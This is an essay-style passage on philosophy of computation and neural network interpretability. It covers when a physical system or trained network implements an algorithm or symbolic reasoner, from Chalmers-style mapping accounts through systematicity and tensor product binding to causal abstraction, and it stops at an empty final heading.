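In their 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation*, Neal Anderson and Piccinini try to rule out bad mappings without appealing to purposes. Their central condition, they explain in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, is that a physical state must carry exactly as much information about how the computation unfolds as the computational state it is paired with.

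The Stanford Encyclopedia applies this condition to a rock warming in the sun. Suppose its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3, and someone maps these temperatures to the automaton states 0, 1, 0, 1. We can tell from the rock's temperature whether the automaton is in state 0 for the first or second time, but we can't tell from the state alone. The mapping fails because the temperature carries too much information. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that the book rejects a construction modelled on Chalmers's for the same reason. The same reasoning would apply to the clock and dial, since we can tell how many steps have passed from the clock's reading but not from the label "A".

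If the inputs count as part of the computation's history, the hand-wired network fails this condition for the adjacent-pairs algorithm. When the first pair is different, we can work out which object had the larger number from which of the pair's two units is positive, but not from the label "different". On 0s and 1s, the network meets the condition for a finer algorithm in which each comparison has three possible results: same, first larger or second larger.

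Anderson and Piccinini do allow a system to implement one computation embedded in another, with some physical details relevant to only one of them. In their reply to Marcin Miłkowski on The Brains Blog, they say that the information must match for both computations. A defender of the adjacent-pairs description would therefore have to justify ignoring which unit is positive. Someone who describes a trained network as a simple algorithm would have to justify ignoring much more, because the network's finely graded hidden states usually carry far more information about the input than the algorithm's states do.

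Researchers might then rescue any mapping by declaring irrelevant any details that don't fit. Miłkowski thinks this is unlikely to work, because leaving out states could break the match between physical and computational transitions. His answer seems strongest for systems with few states, since a hidden state with thousands of numbers gives researchers many more ways to choose what to ignore.

Kersten wonders whether the new account makes the mechanistic one obsolete. Danielle Williams, also on The Brains Blog, observes that the book uses robust mapping for artefacts but returns to the mechanistic account for biological systems. Anderson and Piccinini see no conflict, because they require distinct physical states for each value of each variable, which they consider essentially a mechanistic constraint.

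### One gate, two computations

The gate that computes AND or OR, depending on which voltage stands for 1, is a mild case of one device performing two computations, because the two descriptions are the same with 0 and 1 swapped, and they predict the same voltages. Shagrir describes a gate whose two descriptions group the voltages differently. It responds to three levels of voltage: low (L), medium (M) and high (H). Two high inputs produce a high output, two low inputs produce a low output, and all other combinations produce a medium output. We can count medium as 0 or as 1.

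| Inputs | Output | If M counts as 0 | If M counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, H | H | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, M | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, L | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| M, M | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| M, L | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| L, L | L | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND in the third column and OR in the fourth. Both descriptions hold for every possible input, and both group neighbouring voltages together, so neither relies on arbitrary groupings like those in Putnam's rock.

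Shagrir then combines this gate with a second three-level gate. If medium counts as 0, the second gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, and the two gates together add binary digits. Given 1 and 1, they produce a carry of 1 and a sum digit of 0, which is two in binary. If medium counts as 1, the same machine is a pair of OR gates. The machine's causal structure doesn't determine whether it is an adding machine, because that structure supports both descriptions equally well.

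According to Shagrir, what the states represent settles the matter. Suppose the first gate is part of a sensor. If its low and medium outputs both stand for apples and its high output stands for oranges, the gate computes AND. If someone moves the sensor to a place where medium and high both stand for oranges, it computes OR. Replacing apples and oranges with two colours would make no difference, since all that matters is which voltages have the same content. (Shagrir accepts that the sensor *implements* both automata in Chalmers's sense. He uses content to say which of them is the computation it performs.)

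Michael Rescorla also thinks that content matters. He argues, as Curtis-Trudel mentions, that machines with the same causal structure can compute different numerical functions if they belong to different linguistic communities. For example, suppose a device lights up whenever the last digit of a numeral is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. It detects even numbers for people who use base ten, but not for people who use base thirteen, because their "11" stands for fourteen, which is even, and the device stays dark.

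Frances Egan holds that computation depends on the mathematical content a theory assigns to a system's states, not on what those states represent in the outside world. This mathematical content is the same for any two physically identical systems. Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that something outside the gate can determine which computation it performs, but he denies that this has to be content. The gate's interactions with its surroundings may be enough. If the next component responds to medium as it does to low, that is a reason to group the two together. This suggestion is attractive for hidden states because researchers can check how later layers respond to them without first deciding what they are about.

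Joe Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo think we don't have to choose between AND and OR, because the gate's computation is the three-level pattern itself. Shagrir objects that a two-level sensor and a three-level sensor would then never perform the same computation, even if both did their job by computing AND. Dewhurst concedes that, taken to the extreme, the argument might imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent. This would be a serious problem for the study of networks, because two training runs rarely produce the same weights, and researchers want to say that both networks learned the same algorithm.

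### What it takes for a hidden state to represent something

The semantic account needs a way to tell what a state represents. Matteo Colombo, reviewing Shagrir's book, notes that data structures in conventional computers represent things only because designers and users interpret them. People interpret a network's inputs and outputs the same way, but they normally don't look at its hidden states.

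Jacqueline Harding, who helped write the account of the hand-wired network, proposes three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property:

1. It carries information about the property.
2. The network uses that information to perform its task.
3. It can misrepresent the property.

The first condition is easy to meet. If each of the 16 inputs of 0s and 1s produces a different hidden state, the hidden states carry all the information about the input, including whether x1 = x2 and whether x1 = x3. The second condition is harder to meet because the later layers may not use most of this information.

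To see how the third works, suppose the hand-wired network's x1 − x2 unit is stuck at zero and the input is 1, 0, 0, 0. Both units for the first pair are zero, which normally means "same". The second pair is the same, so the network outputs yes, although the right answer is no. The output would have been right if the first pair had been the same, so a misrepresentation in one part explains the wrong answer.

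However, with that unit stuck, both units are zero exactly when x1 is no smaller than x2, so someone could instead say that they correctly represent that property. To call the state an error, we need a reason to think that the units are supposed to detect equality, which again raises the question of what gives a network's parts their functions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a more basic objection to the semantic account: computer science and the mathematical theory of computation don't seem to presuppose representation. Explaining computation in terms of meaning also risks circularity if we explain meaning in terms of computation. Shagrir replies that the circle is harmless as long as the theory also explains content in non-semantic terms. Harding's first two conditions are a start on such an explanation because they concern only information and its effects, but the third still needs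 an account of error.

### Short mappings and mappings that do the work

Philosophers can also judge a mapping by its complexity. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) treats an interpretation of a physical system as two mappings, one from the system's states to the states of an abstract machine, and one from the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. Counterfactuals that are true of the machine must have counterparts that are true of the system. Millhouse prefers the rival interpretation with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (Millhouse, 2018) explains that this criterion makes implementation a matter of degree and takes the machine's complexity into account, so a complicated machine can justify a longer mapping.

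The criterion works well against mappings that list hidden states one at a time. Such a list needs more entries with every new shape, like the lookup table for the same-or-different task. For the hand-wired network, the single sentence "a pair is the same if its two units hold equal values" covers any number of shapes.

A short mapping can still be bad. We can map the device with a memory and a lookup table to the adjacent-pairs algorithm by saying that the first pair is the same if the first two stored objects match. This takes one sentence too, as does the mapping to the alternate-pairs algorithm. But we, not the device, compare the objects when we apply either mapping.

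Jack Copeland made a similar complaint about the mappings in Putnam's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, whoever constructs such a mapping is the one describing the system, and the computation adds nothing to the description. Copeland thinks we should fix the mapping first and then use the computation to work out the system's later states.

Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) turns this kind of complaint into a test. Suppose someone claims that a waterfall plays chess, given a suitable translation between chess positions and the movements of the water. The test is whether access to the waterfall would help a chess program. Aaronson conjectures that another program could play equally well without the waterfall, using about the same time and memory, which would mean that the translation computes the moves.

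We can apply this test to the same-or-different task. With the memory device, comparing two stored objects takes as long as comparing the original inputs, so the device saves us nothing. The hand-wired network saves very little when the objects are single numbers. But if each object were a picture with a million pixels, comparing two pictures directly could take about a million steps. A network that held the result in two units would let us read it in two steps. (Researchers have a related reason to limit the complexity of probes, since a powerful probe may work out a property that the network itself never computed.)

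Anderson and Piccinini include a similar rule in their condition that people must be able to use the system to compute. The system itself must perform the whole computation, leaving none of it to whatever encodes the inputs or reads the outputs. But they require this only for what they call a strong computational description. A system can implement a computation without being usable, for example because it is too large for anyone to operate.

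David Joslin argues that real computers are a problem for mapping accounts, because features such as virtual memory make the correct mapping very complicated. Virtual memory lets a computer move a program's data between physical locations while the program runs. Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complexity. In Millhouse's favour, the computer keeps its own record of where the data is, and a mapping can refer to that record.

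The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes all such lengths by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters when one mapping has a hundred million entries and the other has one, but matters a great deal when both take a single sentence. Simplicity is therefore more useful for excluding absurd mappings than for choosing between two reasonable ones.

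### Accepting that implementation is cheap

Schweizer thinks all these attempts to restrict implementation are unnecessary. He keeps the simple mapping account and accepts that a bucket of water implements whatever program the human mind runs. This is a problem only for people who believe that implementing the right program is enough to have a mind, and Schweizer rejects that belief. The bucket doesn't hold conversations or make plans, so a theory of the mind has nothing to explain about it.

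Schweizer sets requirements for a mapping to be useful as an explanation, rather than for it to count as an implementation. The mapping must connect a program's formal inputs and outputs to real ones. If we describe a Coca-Cola machine as an automaton, its inputs must be actual coins and its outputs actual cans. The mapping must also follow the causal path from input to output. In a theory of the brain, it should predict both a person's responses to new questions and the brain states that lead to those responses.

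Schweizer requires claims about computation to specify the intermediate steps. Scientists say that part of the brain performs mathematical integration when it converts information about the eye's velocity into information about its position. Schweizer objects that this doesn't specify which algorithm the brain uses, so the claim doesn't even satisfy the simple mapping account. Similarly, a perfect score on the same-or-different task doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. Someone has to say which hidden states correspond to which steps before there is a claim about an algorithm to assess.

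Curtis-Trudel makes implementation relative to a labelling scheme, which groups a system's physical states and assigns a value to each group. He compares this to the philosopher Gottlob Frege's example of a pile of playing cards, which is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs. This doesn't make counting trivial, because there is a right answer once we have decided what to count. Similarly, whether a network implements the adjacent-pairs algorithm is a factual question once we have chosen a labelling scheme. Curtis-Trudel argues in *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism*, on The Brains Blog, that we should ask which schemes best serve our scientific ends, and doubts that a rule for all contexts would add anything.

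The main difficulty with these views is that people who ask whether a network contains a reasoner, or an objective, seem to be asking about the network, not about which descriptions of it are useful. If the conditions for implementation are easy to meet, the claim that a network contains *no* reasoner is almost never true. It can mean only that describing the network as a reasoner isn't useful.

Curtis-Trudel can reply that how useful a description is isn't up to us. He admits that some labelling scheme will fit any prediction, but some schemes make accurate predictions in a wider range of new situations than others. Suppose we choose labels for a network's hidden states and outputs using only inputs of 0s and 1s, then give it A, B, A, C. The adjacent-pairs algorithm predicts a yes and the alternate-pairs algorithm predicts a no, so at least one of them will be wrong. In practice, his view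 therefore requires much the same evidence as the stricter accounts. The two sides still disagree when two descriptions predict everything equally well, because a realist may think that only one is correct.

The table lists what a researcher would have to show about a network to meet each condition, including the counterfactual and causal ones.

| Condition | What the researcher would have to show |
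|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The network would also follow the algorithm on inputs that nobody has recorded. |
| Causal structure | Changing the part that holds one intermediate value affects later parts as the algorithm predicts. |
| Mechanism | The relevant parts have functions that come from design, training or use, so there is a standard by which they can go wrong. |
| Matching information | Each hidden state reveals as much about the course of the algorithm as the state it is paired with, and there is a good reason to ignore any further detail. |
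| Content | The hidden state carries the information, the network uses it, and it can be wrong. |
| Simplicity | The mapping is short for an algorithm of that complexity and doesn't need a new entry for each input. |
| Work done by the network | Reading an intermediate value from the network takes less work than computing it from the input. |
| Explanatory value | With the labels fixed in advance, the algorithm predicts new outputs and hidden states better than its rivals do. |

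## What would make something inside a network a symbolic reasoner

A network can implement an algorithm without being a symbolic reasoner. The hand-wired network for the same-or-different task implements an algorithm that compares adjacent pairs by subtracting numbers, but it can't store a statement or apply a rule to one. The conditions for implementation are the same whether a system sorts lists, adds numbers or draws conclusions. So anyone who claims that a network contains a symbolic reasoner also has to say what kind of algorithm counts as one.

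Suppose a system reads "Ann is taller than Bo" and "Bo is taller than Cy" and answers that Ann is taller than Cy. If it reached this answer by symbolic reasoning, the same internal parts should stand for Bo and for the relation *taller than* in both premises. Fodor and Pylyshyn showed why this matters in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), using the inference that if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" meant something different in each premise, the conclusion wouldn't follow, even if both meanings were transitive. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but we can't infer from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" whether turtles or Ferraris are slower.

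The system also needs variables, which are places that different values can fill. The rule for this inference is that if x is taller than y, and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z. To apply it, the system binds x to Ann, y to Bo and z to Cy, and keeps the three bindings separate while it works. It should be able to bind the same variables to Dee, Eli and Fay, even if it has never seen those names in a premise about height.

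The system must apply a rule according to the form of the premises. Take the rule that if x is taller than y, and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z. From "Ann is taller than Bo" and "Bo is taller than Cy", the system can conclude that Ann is taller than Cy. "Ann is taller than Bo" and "Cy is taller than Bo" mention the same people and the same relation, but the rule doesn't apply because no one fills both of the places marked y. The system must also be able to use a conclusion as a new premise. If it learns that Cy is taller than Dee, it can combine this with its earlier conclusion to work out that Ann is taller than Dee.

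A network could answer the original question without doing any of this. It might give each person a number, set Bo's below Ann's after the first premise and Cy's below Bo's after the second, and then compare Ann's number with Cy's. We could detect this method by giving the network premises that leave the order open. If Ann is taller than both Bo and Cy, the rule doesn't let us conclude anything about which of those two is taller, but their numbers would probably differ, and the network would confidently answer that one of them is taller.

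### Parts and labels

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a symbolic system Classical, and define it as one whose representations have a structure of meaningful parts and whose processes depend on that structure. They add that the physical counterparts of the symbols must cause the system's behaviour. A system that stored well-formed sentences but never used their structure would not qualify.

They illustrate this with two machines that infer A from "A and B". One is a network with a node labelled "A and B" that excites a node labelled "A". The other writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The tape machine's expression "A and B" contains the expression "A" as a part, but the network's "A and B" node doesn't contain its "A" node. Swapping the network's labels wouldn't affect how it runs, whereas changing the tape machine's symbols would change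 its behavior.

A node spread over many units can still lack the right kind of parts. A pattern across a thousand units can stand for "Ann is taller than Bo" as a whole, with no portion of it standing for Ann.

A symbolic reasoner doesn't have to store its rules explicitly. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a computer's program can be wired into it, and that only the data it operates on must be explicit. So a researcher has to find structured representations of the premises in a network and show that later steps depend on their structure, but doesn't have to find a statement of a rule such as transitivity in the weights.

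### The systematicity dispute

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. Their main argument starts from what they call the systematicity of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A person who learned English from a phrase book could know one sentence and not the other, but any native speaker who understands one also understands the other. If both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order, it is easy to explain why anyone who can think one can think the other.

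They make the same argument about inference. We don't meet people who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" and from a similar sentence naming four people, but not from one naming three. A network could easily have such a gap, because its node for the three-person sentence need not be connected to its node for the two-person sentence.

*Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma. Either connectionism can't explain systematicity and fails as a theory of how the mind is organised, or it explains systematicity by implementing a system of structured mental symbols and is no longer an alternative to the symbolic theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement such a system, but think connectionism would then be "at best an implementation theory". That would disappoint a psychologist who hoped to do without symbols, but a trained network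 that implemented such a system would contain a symbolic reasoner.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the dilemma wrongly assumes that the main disagreement is about structure. Connectionists had repeatedly tried to build structured representations in networks.

Symbols don't guarantee systematicity. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, recount an example from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa. A Turing machine that builds sentences from "John", "Mary" and "loves" can be programmed to write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". It builds its sentences from reusable parts, but there is still a gap in what it can write. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, answer that someone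 would have to add a special restriction to produce such a machine, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. This seems right, but it means that systematic behaviour is only evidence of symbols, not proof, and that a single gap doesn't prove symbols are absent.

### Binding with tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky made the best-known attempt to put symbolic structure into a network in his 1990 paper *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. He proposed representing a variable, called a role, and its value, called a filler, with units that each hold the product of one feature of the role and one feature of the filler.

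For example, suppose the taller role is the list (1, 1), the shorter role is (1, −1), and the fillers Ann and Bo are (1, 2) and (3, 1). Binding Ann to the taller role means multiplying each number in the role by each number in the filler, which takes four units. Binding Bo to the shorter role works the same way, and the two results are then added.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
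| Ann in the taller role | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bo in the shorter role | 3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Sum: "Ann is taller than Bo" | 4 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| For comparison: "Bo is taller than Ann" | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The first two units hold the sum of Ann and Bo, so they are the same for both sentences. The last two record who is taller.

To find out who fills a role, a later layer can unbind it. For the taller role, it multiplies the first pair of units by 1 and the second pair by 1, adds them to get (2, 4), and halves the result to get (1, 2), which is Ann. For the shorter role it multiplies the second pair by −1 instead, gets (6, 2), and halves this to (3, 1), which is Bo. (It halves because each role's numbers, squared and added, come to 2.)

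The recovery is exact because the two roles are orthogonal, which means that 1 × 1 + 1 × −1 = 0. If the shorter role were (1, 0), the same procedure for the taller role would give (2.5, 2.5), which is Ann plus half of Bo. Penn notes in *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, a lecture on Smolensky's paper, that linearly independent roles also allow recovery. With the roles (1, 1) and (1, 0), a layer that multiplied the first pair of units by 0 and the second pair by 1 would recover Ann exactly.

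To store both premises, the network needs additional roles that mark which premise each binding belongs to. Without them, adding the code for "Bo is taller than Cy" to the code for "Ann is taller than Bo" puts Ann plus Bo in the taller role and Bo plus Cy in the shorter role. The sum would be the same for "Ann is taller than Cy" and "Bo is taller than Bo". The network also needs a way to check that the same person fills the shorter role in one premise and the taller role in the other. Tensor products provide structured representations and variables, but something else has to supply the rule and the chaining.

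Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product aren't present in the network. When a tape machine writes "A and B", it also writes "A", which can then have effects of its own. When the network holds 4, 3, −2, 1, no unit or group of units holds Ann's code. We can calculate that Ann's code went into the sum, but on their view only the four activations can cause anything. They also objected that nothing about networks in general requires tensor products. According to Eponon and colleagues, Fodor and McLaughlin considered the connectionist architecture "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and unsystematic designs.

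The objection about causes is weaker than it seems because we can change one filler without changing the other. Suppose Dee's code is (2, 0). Adding 1, −2, 1, −2 to the four units gives 5, 1, −1, −1. Unbinding then recovers Dee as the taller person and still recovers Bo as the shorter. If the network then concludes that Dee is taller than Cy, the filler affects what the network does, even though it has no units of its own. Sprevak's examples of radio signals sharing the same space count against requiring a computational part to have its own location in order to be a cause. A later section describes how researchers have looked for changes of this kind in language models.

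The objection about architecture remains. Tensor products show that a network can have parts that matter, but we have to examine a particular trained network to find out whether it has them.

### Attention as variable binding

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, use an operation called attention that resembles unbinding. For each word or word fragment, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It scores how well one position's query matches the keys at other positions, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the values.

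*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) interprets keys as roles and values as fillers. A query can then look up who fills the taller role. If Ann's key gets a weight of 0.99 and Bo's gets 0.01, attention returns (1.02, 1.99), which is close to Ann's code. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, it returns (1.8, 1.6), a blend that matches neither person's code. Each layer adds its results to a running total, much as a tensor product representation sums its bindings.

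Dhayalkar says the interpretation works best when keys for different roles are nearly orthogonal and each query puts most of its weight on a few positions. In real models, keys overlap, attention often spreads across many positions, and one attention component may perform several functions. Bindings then interfere with each other, which Dhayalkar suggests is why language models sometimes confuse variables.

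This is a proposal about how to interpret transformers, and it is supported mostly by the form of the equations. Every transformer computes attention by the same formula, even one with random weights, so the formula can't show that a particular model binds variables. To show that, a researcher would also have to find that the model's keys encode roles such as *taller*, that they do so for new names, and that later layers use the fillers that attention retrieves.

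### Implementing an algorithm and approximating it

A network implements a symbolic algorithm if its internal states go through the algorithm's steps as the conditions on implementation require. It approximates the algorithm if it usually gives the same answers by other means. For example, a network could solve many height problems by naming the first person mentioned as the tallest. This works for "Ann is taller than Bo, and Bo is taller than Cy" but fails when the premises come in the opposite order.

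A network that implements a symbolic reasoner can still make mistakes. Most people can't follow the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and connectionists had cited such sentences as evidence that people don't process language with recursive rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people have the rules but run out of memory. They pointed out that people easily understand other recursive sentences, such as one about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. We would expect errors from limited memory to become more common as a chain of premises gets longer, but not to depend on whether the people in it are called Ann or Dee.

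An approximation is more likely to make errors that follow the training data. Goodale and Mascarenhas found several such errors in a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in *Nature* in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Each problem given to the transformer shows some nonsense words with the coloured discs they stand for, then asks for a translation of a new phrase. One word might stand for a red disc, and another might mean "repeat three times".

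Lake and Baroni reported that their best model was perfectly systematic on their test. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave it 100 random phrases from the same kind of language, trying each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The model translated 51 phrases correctly under all the assignments, 24 under some and 25 under none. For one phrase pattern, it was right 62 per cent of the time when the new colour was green but only 16 per cent when it was yellow, whereas a rule with a variable for the colour would treat the two alike.

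They also changed the rule for repeating a disc. The model had trained on rules that produced between two and eight discs, and it couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. The failure at nine could come from a real counting procedure that only goes up to eight. But when they trained a new model without any rules that produced four discs, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat a disc four times. A counter that can reach five has to pass four, so this gap is strong evidence of approximation. These results come from small models trained on one narrow task, so we can't infer from them what today's large language models do.

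In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) cites similar errors in older language models, such as answers that changed when only the numbers in a problem were altered. Zhang concludes that the feed-forward parts of a transformer can only match patterns and can't carry out exact symbolic operations. The errors support the view that those models were approximating on those problems. The claim that transformers can't do more is much harder to accept, since a network can be wired to perform the basic operations of a computer, as Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves acknowledge.

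### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Goodale and Mascarenhas think even perfect scores would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. They imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four sentences would produce perfectly systematic behaviour, but it wouldn't explain why every such mind has all four and no others. A theory that divides the sentences into a, b and R explains this.

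They add that these minds might still be implemented as a list, which is probably the most efficient design for such a small language. The dispute often confuses what best explains why a whole population of minds is systematic with what each mind contains. A symbolic theory might be the best explanation for the population even though no individual mind contains the symbols as working parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn require symbols to cause behaviour, so by their standard a mind that used only the list would not be a symbolic system.

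Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that researchers have often tested behaviour while claiming to address Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about representations. They warn that a test may not require the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, some animals passed a test of understanding *same* and *different* by responding to how varied a set of items was, without comparing the relations.

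Vegner and colleagues make tests more demanding by using three levels of systematicity that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. At the weakest level, a system handles new combinations of words if each word appears in a position it occupied in training. The middle level extends this to sentences inside other sentences. At the strongest level, words can appear in entirely new positions. If Cy was always the shorter person in training, a strongly systematic network could still use the premise "Cy is taller than Ann".

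A network might pass even a well-designed test by using a method nobody considered. It might also fail even though it has structured representations, because a later, unsystematic part of the network can't use them. Vegner and colleagues therefore recommend examining the representations directly, whether or not the network passes.

### Search spread through a network

Where to look for chaining in a network depends partly on whether the network has a separate search routine that it calls repeatedly, as conventional programs often do. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that networks probably don't. ("Mesa-optimization" means optimization that a trained network does itself, as opposed to the optimization done by the training process.) The post compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move and relies on habits shaped by years of slower analysis.

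Part of the argument in the post is that a network has limited space for such a routine. Information passes once through a fixed number of layers, so a network can't run one routine over and over as a program can. It would need a copy of the routine in each layer, and those weights may be more useful for something else. Another part of the evidence is that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, had a higher rating than the best human players even without its separate tree search. This suggests that a network can play very well by judging positions, although, as noted in the post, this one might have been simulating moves internally.

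The post predicts that networks trained on small optimization problems won't rediscover the textbook algorithms, and that a language model will use different internal machinery for chess and Go. One commenter disagreed, expecting a network with enough layers to learn the textbook method for the knapsack problem (choosing which items to pack within a weight limit). Another disagreed by pointing to evidence that transformers do something close to gradient descent, a standard optimization procedure, when they learn from examples in their input. The limit on layers applies only to a single pass, because a model that writes out intermediate steps can read them back and continue.

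A symbolic algorithm can be spread across several parts of a network. If each layer had a copy of the rule for *taller than*, one layer could combine neighbouring premises, the next could combine those conclusions, and so on. The distance covered would double with each layer, so three layers could connect people eight steps apart. A small transformer discussed later, which chains backward from its goal, also spreads its steps over layers. A collection of unrelated shortcuts, such as one for lists in descending order and another for common names, would count against the network being a symbolic reasoner. A network without a search module could have either a distributed algorithm or a collection of shortcuts.

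### A reasoner without symbols

Some definitions of reasoning don't require internal structure. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask when we can interpret a system's states as the beliefs of a Bayesian reasoner, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives.

Their account starts with a machine, which has a set of states and a rule for how each input changes them. To read it as a reasoner, we choose a mapping from its states to beliefs and a model that gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis. In the simplest case, where the truth doesn't change over time, the reading is consistent if the following holds whenever input *s* can move the machine from state *y* to state *y′*:

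belief in *h* at *y* × probability of *s* given *h* = probability of *s* expected at *y* × belief in *h* at *y′*

This is Bayes' theorem with the machine's states in place of "before" and "after".

One of their examples is a machine that stores a single number *k*, adding 1 to it when it receives +1 and subtracting 1 when it receives −1. We can read the machine as inferring which of two biased coins is producing its inputs, where the first gives +1 three-quarters of the time and the second gives −1 three-quarters of the time. On this reading, the probability it assigns to the first coin is 1/(1 + 3^−k), which is 1/2 when *k* is 0, 3/4 when *k* is 1 and 9/10 when *k* is 2.

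The step from 1 to 2 shows that the reading is consistent. At *k* = 1, the expected probability of +1 is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4, or 5/8. Bayes' theorem gives a new belief of 9/16 divided by 5/8, which is 9/10. The machine only counts, but its updates are correct at every step. It has no representation of a coin, no variables and no stored rule, so it is a Bayesian reasoner by this standard but not a symbolic one.

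The condition covers every state and every possible input, so a recording of one run wouldn't be enough. Virgo and colleagues also prove that if every state of a finite machine can lead to every other on any input, every available reading assigns the same belief to all its states. Such a machine can't be keeping track of the evidence, because any input could leave it in any state.

The condition still allows several kinds of trivial reading. Every machine is a reasoner under a model with nothing to find out, because it can hold the same belief forever. The condition also doesn't limit what the reasoner believes after an input it considered impossible, because Bayes' theorem doesn't define an update for that case. Suppose one of a machine's inputs, such as silence, leaves its state unchanged. We can choose a model in which silence is the only possible input under every hypothesis. Silence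 then correctly changes nothing, and every other input counts as impossible, so we can assign any beliefs we like to the machine's states. Virgo and colleagues mention possible repairs, including a ban on models that treat any input as impossible.

Even with these cases ruled out, more than one reading would remain. If we assume that the two coins are biased nine to one instead of three to one, the counting machine is still consistent, but the state *k* = 1 stands for a belief of 9/10 instead of 3/4. Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine's internal workings can't settle which reading is correct, and suggest that its design or evolutionary history might. Their account also doesn't cover whether the beliefs are true, since it doesn't refer to the machine's actual surroundings. Two researchers can therefore agree that a network is a consistent reasoner but disagree about what it believes.

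## Causal abstraction, a mathematical test of implementation

Chalmers required an object's parts to affect one another as an automaton's components do, but he gave no procedure for finding the parts or measuring their effects. Causal abstraction turns his causal account into a test researchers can run on a neural network. They represent both the network and the algorithm as causal models, then check whether changing one has the same effects as making the matching change to the other.

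### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for each variable that sets its value from the values of others. The adjacent-pairs algorithm becomes a causal model with seven variables. Four are the inputs, x1 to x4. The variable s1 is 1 if x1 = x2 and 0 otherwise, and s2 does the same for x3 and x4. The last variable is the answer, which is yes if s1 = s2 and no otherwise. Running the model means working forward from the inputs until every variable has a value. On the input 1, 0, 0, 1, s1 and s2 are both 0, so the answer is yes.

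An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. If we hold s2 at 1 while the input is still 1, 0, 0, 1, the answer changes to no. The inputs and s1 keep their values, because an intervention affects only the variables that depend on the one we fixed.

A network is a causal model too. Its variables are its units, and each unit's rule is the weighted sum and non-linear step that produce its activation. Most other computing systems also fit the definition, including a Turing machine, whose variables are the squares of its tape.

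### The matching condition

Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. Comparing them takes two translations. The first, τ (tau), turns a complete set of activations into values for the algorithm's variables. The second, ω (omega), turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The two models match if the following holds for every intervention *i* that ω translates:

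τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

To compute the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the activations. To compute the right side, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. The two sides must give the same value for every variable in the algorithm. Setting the inputs counts as an intervention, so the condition covers ordinary runs as well as experiments on the hidden states.

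In the simplest case, which Geiger, Harding and Icard call constructive abstraction, each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to its own group of units, and no unit belongs to two groups. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any such grouping comes down to three operations. For the hand-wired network, they are:

1. Ignore some units, here the four in the second hidden layer.
2. Merge units into variables. The x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 units together become s1, and the two units for the other pair become s2.
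3. Merge values. The activations 1, 0 and 0, 1 both count as "different", and 0, 0 counts as "same".

The same operations also connect one algorithm to a coarser one. Bubble sort passes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, so it turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3 on the first pass and 1, 2, 3 on the second. If we ignore the individual comparisons, we get an algorithm with one step per pass. If we also merge the passes, only the unsorted and sorted lists are left. A machine that runs bubble sort implements all three algorithms, which are compatible because each coarser one only leaves out detail from the one before it.

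### One swap, worked through

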